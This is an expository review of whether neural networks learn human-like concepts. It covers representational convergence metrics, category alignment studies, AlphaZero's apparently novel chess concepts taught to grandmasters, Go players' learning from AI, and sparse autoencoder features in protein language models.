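The simplest reason to expect networks to learn human concepts is that people produce the training data. ImageNet's labels are human categories, so a classifier has to separate the things that people separate. A language model learns to predict words, and people chose those words using their own concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment in which language models trained on text arranged colours much as people perceive them, and found roughly the same arrangement using how often colours appear together in photos. The training-data explanation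 doesn't apply to a program like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

Another reason to expect convergence doesn't depend on human data. Collisions between the air molecules in a room soon wash out the details of where each one started, so little more than the air's temperature, pressure and volume is useful for predicting what it will do an hour later. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalises from cases like this in his *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that only a small summary of most systems matters for predicting things far away from them, and that a wide variety of learners, human or artificial, will find the same summaries. Freiesleben discusses a related idea from philosophy, *natural kinds*, which are categories that exist independently of human goals, such as the chemical elements. But the elements existed long before anyone had a concept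 of them, so a network that finds natural kinds could also find some that people haven't.

Huh and colleagues propose a broader claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks with different training goals and kinds of data are approaching one shared representation of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, and they expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

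They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The ideal network of this kind makes the inner product of its activations for *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

If bread appears in 10% of scenes, butter in 10% and both in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)), or about 1.6. These frequencies are properties of the scenes, so a network trained on photos and one trained on sentences would learn the same value.

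The proof requires events, photos and sentences to correspond one to one, which they don't in real data. Huh and colleagues point out that a photo can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that language may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They found that a language model's representation of a caption matched a vision model's representation of the photo better when the caption was more detailed, which suggests that missing information limits convergence.

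### Measuring similarity

Researchers compare two networks by looking at which inputs each network represents as similar. They can't compare the activations entry by entry, because the networks may have different numbers of entries, and the same entry can mean different things in each. They run both networks on the same inputs and, for each network, compute a similarity for every pair of inputs, usually the inner product of the two activations. The resulting table is the network's *kernel*. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model photos and the language model the photos' captions.

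*Mutual nearest neighbours* uses only the closest inputs. For each input, researchers find its *k* nearest neighbours in each network, compute the share that appears on both lists, and average over all inputs. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the whole table. After subtracting each network's mean activation, it computes

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where *K* and *L* are the two kernels and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

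The two measures can give very different scores. Suppose network A places six photos along a line, with a car and a truck at 0 and 1, a cat and a dog at 10 and 11, and an apple and a pear at 20 and 21. Network B puts the animals at 0 and 1, the vehicles at 10 and 11, and the fruit at 20 and 21. Every photo has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score with *k* = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only about 0.25, because the networks arrange the three groups differently.

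Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by how many nearest neighbours their representations shared. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other, while weaker models varied more. On photos and captions from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text also matched the vision models better. However, the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten (*k* = 10). Two unrelated networks would share almost none. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

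### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can also look more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they learned, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

One is *width*, the number of entries in an activation. CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, and this baseline rises with width. If both activations are random noise with *d* entries, CKA on *n* inputs is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.27 for 384 entries and 0.8 for 4,096. The baseline for real activations is usually lower, because they vary mostly along a few directions. The baseline for nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on width.

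Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both as follows:

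1. Compute the score *s* with each photo paired with its own caption, including the search over layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that the pairs are random, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
3. Find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores reach.
4. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

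Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The networks became more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods and not on one overall arrangement. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Their results show little evidence of global convergence but don't rule it out, and the language models they tested (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) are several years old.

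Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the dispute by ranking the criteria for agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic claim concerns the strongest criterion, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is close to the weakest. Networks A and B in the example above would count as converged only by the weak criterion.

Other results suggest a closer match. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict how a scene changes, and found that a simple mapping from one network's representation to another's preserved planning performance for several pairs of good models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared the directions that make a language model more likely to say a word with those that make an image classifier more likely to predict a class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the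 words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto the other's, even for words left out of the fitting. Because a rotation preserves all distances and angles, this is evidence that the models share more than which concepts are near each other. However, each direction corresponds to a word or a class label, so the comparison can't include concepts without names.

### Same boundaries, different structure

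Similarity between networks is only indirect evidence that they share concepts with people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models with the results of classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories, such as how typical a robin is of birds.

To compare the models' categories with human ones, the researchers grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match from 0 for chance level to 1 for identical groups. The average score was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times its size.

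For typicality, they measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for the category name, expecting "robin" to be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The models therefore recovered the boundaries of human categories much better than the structure inside them. But the test measures only the distance between two vectors, and a model could represent typicality in some other way, just as the Othello network tracked the board even though linear probes for "black" and "white" failed on it.

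Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score for a set of categories is the sum of the number of bits a category carries about which item it contains and the average squared distance of items from the category's centre. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters scored lower than human categories, but this is weak evidence about efficiency, because the clustering method chooses groups to make those distances small, while people formed their categories without access to a model's vectors.

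Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people and a network on the same task, which was to pick the odd one out from photos of three objects. They had 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects, and simulated 20 million choices by the image classifier VGG-16, treating the pair with the largest inner product as the two that belong together. They then fitted a small set of non-negative dimensions to predict each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

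The network's and people's overall similarity judgments had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched individual dimensions reached 0.80. Human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as being food-related, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture of the two. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was weak for some animals and strong for some photos of cages and mesh. Images generated to maximise each of the network's dimensions generally fitted the label people had given that dimension, so this usual check would not have revealed the difference. The network also often picked the same odd one out as people did, but based on different dimensions.

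A representation like this "animal" dimension is close to what the philosopher Boge calls a *functional concept proxy*. Freiesleben explains that such a proxy functions as a concept in some contexts but doesn't capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Someone who relies on the label "animal" can therefore predict the network's behaviour well enough on ordinary photos but be misled on unusual ones.

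Language models seem to match people more closely on the same task. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2024) analysed odd-one-out judgments by GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 for 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 66 dimensions described the judgments, that most were easy to interpret, and that they aligned strongly with human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. But the dimensions came from the models' answers, not their activations, so they may not show how the models reach those answers.

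The dimensions underlying human judgments don't always have tidy names either. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 of them, including "wood-related or brown" and "oriented or many things". An "or" in a label can mean that nobody has found the right word, as when a unit for vertical rails was labeled "cradle or autobus or fire escape".

Agreement also varies with the kind of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and language model ratings of about 4,442 words. Its preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports strong agreement on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and weaker agreement on sensory and motor features. This fits Huh and colleagues' point that models can learn from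 text only what it contains.

### What networks share with each other

Pierucci and colleagues separate the question of whether networks converge with each other from the question of whether they converge with humans. Two independently trained networks could learn the same distinction even if no person uses it or has a description for it. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are a possible example, because they are patterns in the photos that any network trained on those photos could learn. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a similarity score doesn't determine what a representation is about, so two networks could agree because both track a spurious correlation.

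Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested how often shared representations are nameable. For each of 162 vision models, they computed how similar the activations were between photos, using 22,248 photos, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke each model's similarity table into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, compared with a typical score of 0.84 between separate analyses of the same model.

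People then looked at the 64 photos with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions, and said whether the photos had a meaning in common, an appearance in common, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared dimensions, they said the photos had a meaning in common, with or without a common appearance. The widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments and activity in the visual cortex of macaques better than the less shared ones did.

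People can recognize most of the dimensions that vision models share, which is good evidence against the idea that networks are converging on an alien way of seeing. But the photos show kinds of object that people have names for, which makes nameable dimensions more likely to appear. The model-specific dimensions also contributed as much to a model's similarity table as the shared ones. Some of them may be combinations of ordinary concepts and others may be distinctions that people lack, but the raters' answers can't separate these cases.

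### Whether capability narrows the gap

Hewitt and colleagues describe an opposing view they call "automatic convergence". Its supporters argue that the overlap between human and machine concepts has grown quickly, since models that recently struggled to write a coherent paragraph now write poetry and code. They expect further scaling to close the gap. Hewitt and colleagues, who expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, reply that it may appear to narrow only while machines are approaching human performance.

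The disagreement is partly about different systems. Hewitt and colleagues' examples of superhuman performance are AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which each do one narrow job (playing Go and predicting protein structures). Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that have to do many tasks well, because a shortcut "detached from reality" may work better for a single task. So both sides could be right about the systems they have in mind. Huh and colleagues also concede that some of the convergence may come from researchers, who often set out to build systems that imitate people.

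For general systems, the evidence is mixed and shows neither a steady approach to human concepts nor a widening gap. In the 2023 preprint on word ratings, GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5, but its gains were associated with its additional training on images, so they may not come from scale. Shani and colleagues found that the type of model mattered more than its size for agreement with human categories. When they tracked one model, OLMo-7B, through training, it reached 80% of its final agreement in the first 10% of training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that neither size nor performance explained which vision models had more widely shared dimensions.

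The comparisons with people also use everyday objects and words, and they test models much weaker than today's strongest. Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their analysis required access to the models' internal vectors. If the concepts of models and humans diverge in areas where a system outperforms every human, tests using everyday examples such as robins and penguins are unlikely to reveal it.

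## New chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a better domain than everyday objects in which to look for concepts that only machines have. Programs have outplayed the best humans since the 1990s, and centuries of study have left a fairly good record of what people know about the game.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies, and selects the most promising line of play. During training, the network learns to predict the moves that the search selects and the results of the games.

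### Concepts that players already had

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for known chess concepts. They labelled positions automatically using the conventional chess engine Stockfish, whose code scores ideas such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and material (the pieces' total value). They also programmed 116 concepts themselves, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a probe on every layer at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

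For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off. Probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights typically did poorly, so training had made these concepts easier to read out. AlphaZero was trained without any human games, so this result can't come from human data.

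The researchers also used the difference in the number of each kind of piece to predict the network's estimate of the result. By 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn, with a knight or bishop worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. King safety and mobility became important later than material. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero and reached a similar view before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood the value of the pieces, and that the next improvement came mainly from king safety.

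McGrath and colleagues found that the concepts can be read from the network's activations and help predict its evaluation, but they did not intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses the concepts.

The probes' largest errors suggest that AlphaZero's version of a familiar concept can differ from Stockfish's. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 extreme cases where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network probably has to anticipate such captures itself.

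Some concepts also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. The accuracy of probes for Stockfish's "threats" score rose and then fell during training. After about 100,000 steps, one of Stockfish's material scores was harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues split the activations into factors without using labels. They recognized some factors but could not explain most of those in the later layers. The unexplained factors could be concepts that only machines use, steps in choosing a move, or familiar ideas in an awkward form. Probes can't distinguish between these possibilities because each probe can only test for a concept that someone has already specified.

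AlphaZero's choices also vary between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's third moves equally good. One trained copy of AlphaZero gave these moves probabilities of 93% and 2%, while another gave them 6% and 89%. So when one copy plays differently from people, the difference may just be a habit of that copy rather than knowledge that people lack.

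### Turning a line of play into a vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of their 2023 preprint, tried to find concepts without naming them first. They looked for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a purpose:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points of Elo, a rating scale on which this gap means that the stronger side should score about 61%. Keep positions from AlphaZero's games where the two networks prefer different moves. Concepts behind these moves are likely to have developed late in training.
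2. Run the search on each position. Record the line of play that it chooses and a line that it rejects, and drop pairs that the search rates about equally.
3. Record the network's activation at every step of both lines. Call these *z*⁺ₜ for the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ for the rejected one.
4. Find the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries, ‖*v*‖₁, such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.
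5. Add further comparisons with rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, to reduce noise.

The fourth step is a *convex optimisation* problem, so any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall. The researchers try to keep irrelevant information out of a concept by minimising ‖*v*‖₁, which tends to set most entries of *v* to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

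As written, the condition has a trivial solution, since *v* = 0 satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A working version needs a gap, for example *v* · (*z*⁺ₜ − *z*⁻ₜ) ≥ 1. Suppose that activations have three entries and that each line has two steps:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, −0.5, 0.5) |

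The smallest vector that meets the condition is *v* = (1, 0, 0). With this vector, the chosen line scores 3 and 4, and the rejected line scores 1 and 3. The concept does not depend on the other two entries of the activation.

One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 entries, far more than the number of comparisons a single position gives. Some vector will therefore almost always separate the two lines, even if the plan has no general idea behind it. Most of the vectors found this way could be useless, so the method relies heavily on the filters that follow to remove them.

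### Filtering the candidates

The first filter is teachability. For each vector, the researchers collect *prototypes*, other positions where the search's chosen line scores higher on *v* than a rejected line at every step. They then look for a student, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agrees with the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The student trains on some of the prototypes to match the final network's move probabilities, and the researchers test it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

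The surviving concepts could be taught with little training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student network matched the final network's moves on new prototypes as often as checkpoints with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training did. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

However, students trained on prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore teach something broader than one concept, such as how a stronger version of AlphaZero tends to play.

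The second filter is novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of perpendicular directions that describe each group of activations. They then rebuilt *v* from the first *k* directions of each set and compared the errors:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions).

Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and the first AlphaZero direction is (0, 1). Approximating *v* with the human direction alone leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, and using the AlphaZero direction alone leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and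 17 or 18 would pass both.

Schut and colleagues also counted the independent directions that AlphaZero's games and the grandmasters' games each cover in a layer. AlphaZero's games covered more in one late layer (8,269 to 7,857) and in another (6,771 to 6,544). In two layers between them, the counts were equal (64 each) or nearly equal (88 and 86). The researchers take AlphaZero's higher counts as evidence that its games contain concepts that human games lack.

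This evidence and the novelty filter are both indirect because they compare positions from games, which depend on how people play as well as on what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely use it because it is risky, and a database of games won't show that they understand it. The filter also probably favours AlphaZero's directions, since the researchers found the candidate vectors in AlphaZero's games. A familiar idea could therefore pass the filter if it is common in those games.

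### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four top grandmasters, all of whom have held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles made from the prototypes, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never described the concepts to the players or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

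Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Each player therefore saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting those repeated in the second phase. No two players worked on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
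| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

Schut and colleagues report the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15. In their preprint, they gave the final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average matches the table, since 11/13 is about 0.85, but the standard error looks too small. Each concept's change must be a whole number of puzzles, so eight gains, three zeros and two losses that add up to 11 have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard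 errors above zero, not seven. That is still some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only four people.

### A concept that one grandmaster learned

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster played White's ninth move by putting a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

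The only lasting difference is Black's pawn on h6, which weakens the protection around the king. A few moves later, Black moves a knight so that a bishop attacks White's queen. White gives up the queen for the knight and the bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual values. White still stands better after this exchange, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. One line that follows includes a pawn sacrifice in front of White's king, which gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". The sacrifice goes against the standard advice to keep material and protect the king.

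Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that this description may not capture the whole concept and that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They also built a graph showing how often the concept occurs together with known ones and how strongly they are related. The concept had positive links to White's "space" and to "recapture". These links relate it to familiar concepts but don't define it, and someone who knew only the links would probably not find the bishop move.

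Schut and colleagues also find other concepts difficult to name. In a puzzle for one of them, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They summarize the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and say that any such label oversimplifies it.

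The five concepts without improvement are harder to interpret, because a grandmaster might have failed to learn the idea, already known it, or received harder puzzles in the last phase. Schut and colleagues mention variation in difficulty and overthinking as possible causes. With four puzzles before and four after, it is hard to tell whether a player didn't learn a concept or was unlucky.

The same doubt applies to the successes. Suppose the grandmaster could already solve two of the eight puzzles for the concept with the bishop move. A random split would put both in the last phase about 21% of the time (15 of 70 possible splits). The score would then rise from zero to two without any learning.

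### Did the players learn the concepts?

The grandmaster study had no control group. Schut and colleagues could have had other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, with its solutions, before trying the same final puzzles. They included a comparison like this for the machine students. Without one for the grandmasters, we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts, became familiar with AlphaZero's style, or thought harder about strange-looking moves the second time.

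Schut and colleagues accept that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive ideas. They argue that priming should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players already look for such ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first, so priming could still have had a large effect on what they looked for.

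The scoring adds to the problem, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player got no credit for a move that was almost as good. A player's score could also improve if they learned to guess what a program would play. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero made a quiet move instead of continuing an attack, a grandmaster might choose the quiet move more often without understanding why it works.

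*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises a different objection. It argues that strong players often recognize an idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move later on. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but it is hard to see that the queen sacrifice several moves later works only with the pawn on h6. So the grandmaster may have missed the move because AlphaZero calculates better, not because it has a concept that people lack.

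The players' ability to calculate probably didn't improve much during the study, so calculation alone doesn't explain their higher scores. But they could have learned which moves are worth calculating, and that might be the main use of a chess concept for a human player.

The method can't fully separate concepts from calculation. The activations come from positions along a line that the search selected, so the vector may partly describe what the search found by looking ahead. The student test reduces this worry because it uses the network's own move preferences without search, and students improved on new positions.

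### Were the concepts new?

Schut and colleagues say that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a new idea can always resemble older, more general ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term advantage. They think an idea can still be new if it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces where people would normally play differently. The grandmasters' reactions partly support this, since they called some moves "something new" and described one idea as hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

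Schut and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require any new basic concepts. People learn which concepts usually matter in which positions, and these habits may stop them from considering others. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also aims for the best move in every position, while a human player may choose moves that are difficult for a particular opponent. The difference may therefore lie in when AlphaZero applies known concepts and how it combines them.

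This claim is weaker than saying that AlphaZero discovered a wholly unfamiliar concept, and the evidence fits it better. Schut and colleagues describe every idea in terms that players already have, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen. Players may lack a rule for when to do these things. A person could perhaps learn that rule from examples without being able to state it, which would put the concept on the third of the four levels of nameability described earlier.

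By the time of the study, AlphaZero's ideas had been public for years, and players had studied its games and extracted patterns from them. According to Lichess, one of the four participants was Kramnik, who had analysed AlphaZero's games for the 2022 paper, so some of the style was probably not new to him.

### Later work on a different chess network

As in AlphaZero's network, known concepts become harder to read in the later layers of a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of probe on this network for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They used 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. Their sparse linear probes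 were right about 80–85% of the time in layers 2 to 5, but typically 50–65% of the time by layer 15 of 18.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". The fall in accuracy is real, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. A late layer has to output a move, so the network may drop information about the centre once it has used it. McGrath and colleagues suggested something similar about AlphaZero, whose later blocks might be selecting moves or computing things outside their list of concepts. The concept could also remain in a form that linear probes can't read, as colour did in the Othello network. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe, but it was less accurate than the linear probes even in the early layers, so its failure in later layers doesn't rule this out.

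Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the concepts carry over to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorized openings useless. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on 240 Chess960 positions. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their results table shows drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the network recognizing memorized patterns instead of general principles. But a probe can also do worse on a new kind of position because of what the probe learned, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both variants.

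Neither finding identifies a machine-only concept. Lomasov and colleagues show where six human concepts become hard to find but don't say what replaces them.

### What people learned from Go programs

The evidence from Go covers many more people than the evidence from chess. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play its move 37 against Lee Sedol. The program chose the move anyway, but the estimate doesn't show why.

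*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, said computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about the game after he lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He would go as far as to say that nobody had touched the edge of the truth of Go. Later studies tried to measure how much people have learned about the game since.

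*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of professionals' moves to be fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. By their measure, quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

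Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to check whether the program caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to it and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The grandmaster study lacks such a comparison. The Go result supports the claim that access to the program improved play, but not that players learned any particular concept from it.

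In 2023, Shin and colleagues also reported that new kinds of moves became more common and were associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes this as a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. The review also suggests that the programs enabled players to devise previously unexplored strategies.

Players could also produce new and better moves by copying the program. *Hybrid social learning* reports that, across 300 years of human Go games, players' moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, with a steep increase after 2017. It suggests that people may copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. Copying alone would raise move quality, especially in openings, where the same positions recur and players can memorize the right reply.

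To tell copying from understanding, researchers would need to test players on positions they could not have memorized. The last phase of the grandmaster study tried this with new puzzles, but only on a very small scale. The Go studies have far more data, but a new move alone doesn't show whether the player could explain it or use the idea elsewhere.

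## Unannotated features in models of proteins and genomes

If a feature in a protein model is active at the same position in hundreds of related proteins and no database mentions that position, a biologist can change the amino acid there and measure whether the protein still works. This experiment checks the feature against evidence from outside the model, whereas the grandmaster study could check AlphaZero's ideas only against AlphaZero's own solutions.

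A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. A *protein language model* learns from millions of these strings to predict the next letter or fill in hidden ones. It can do this because evolution leaves patterns in the strings. Mutations at positions that a protein depends on tend to die out, so the same letter appears there in many species. Positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. *Genome language models* do a similar task with the four letters of DNA.

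Protein and genome models can be trained without human-written text, in which case they can't learn biologists' categories from language. But biologists often define a *motif*, a short pattern associated with a function, by lining up sequences that share the function and looking for what stays the same. A model trained on the same sequences could plausibly find some of the same motifs.

### Three senses of "new"

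When a feature matches no annotation, it may be new in one of three senses:

- *Unlisted*: the database lacks the entry, but specialists know the concept and would recognize this case of it.
- *Undiscovered*: specialists don't know the fact, but existing terms could state it. "Changing this amino acid makes the protein more stable" would be an example.
- *Inexpressible*: biologists have no terms for what the feature tracks, so they would have to learn it from examples or coin a word.

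A feature that represents an undiscovered fact may still involve only concepts people already have. Most of the published unannotated features are just missing from existing annotations, and a few may represent undiscovered facts. None is a good example of a concept that people cannot express.

### Matching protein features to a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small, 8-million-parameter version of the protein language model ESM-2. For each of its six layers, they expanded the 320-dimensional activations into 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed annotations, such as where a protein binds a metal ion. This resembles Network Dissection, with amino acids in place of pixels and Swiss-Prot concepts in place of Broden's.

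Simon and Zou scored each match using *precision*, the share of a feature's activations that fall on annotated amino acids, and *recall*, the share of annotated cases that the feature finds. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). One feature was active on only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain (a domain is a section of a protein that folds as a unit). Its precision was 1, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if a feature was active anywhere in it, which raised this one's recall and F1 to 1.

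A feature counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, gives 2,309 features. The difference is smaller as a share, at about 25% of features and 14% of units, but the features covered up to 143 concepts and the units only 15.

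When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids. The fuzzing scores that Heap and colleagues studied distinguished trained from random language models less clearly.

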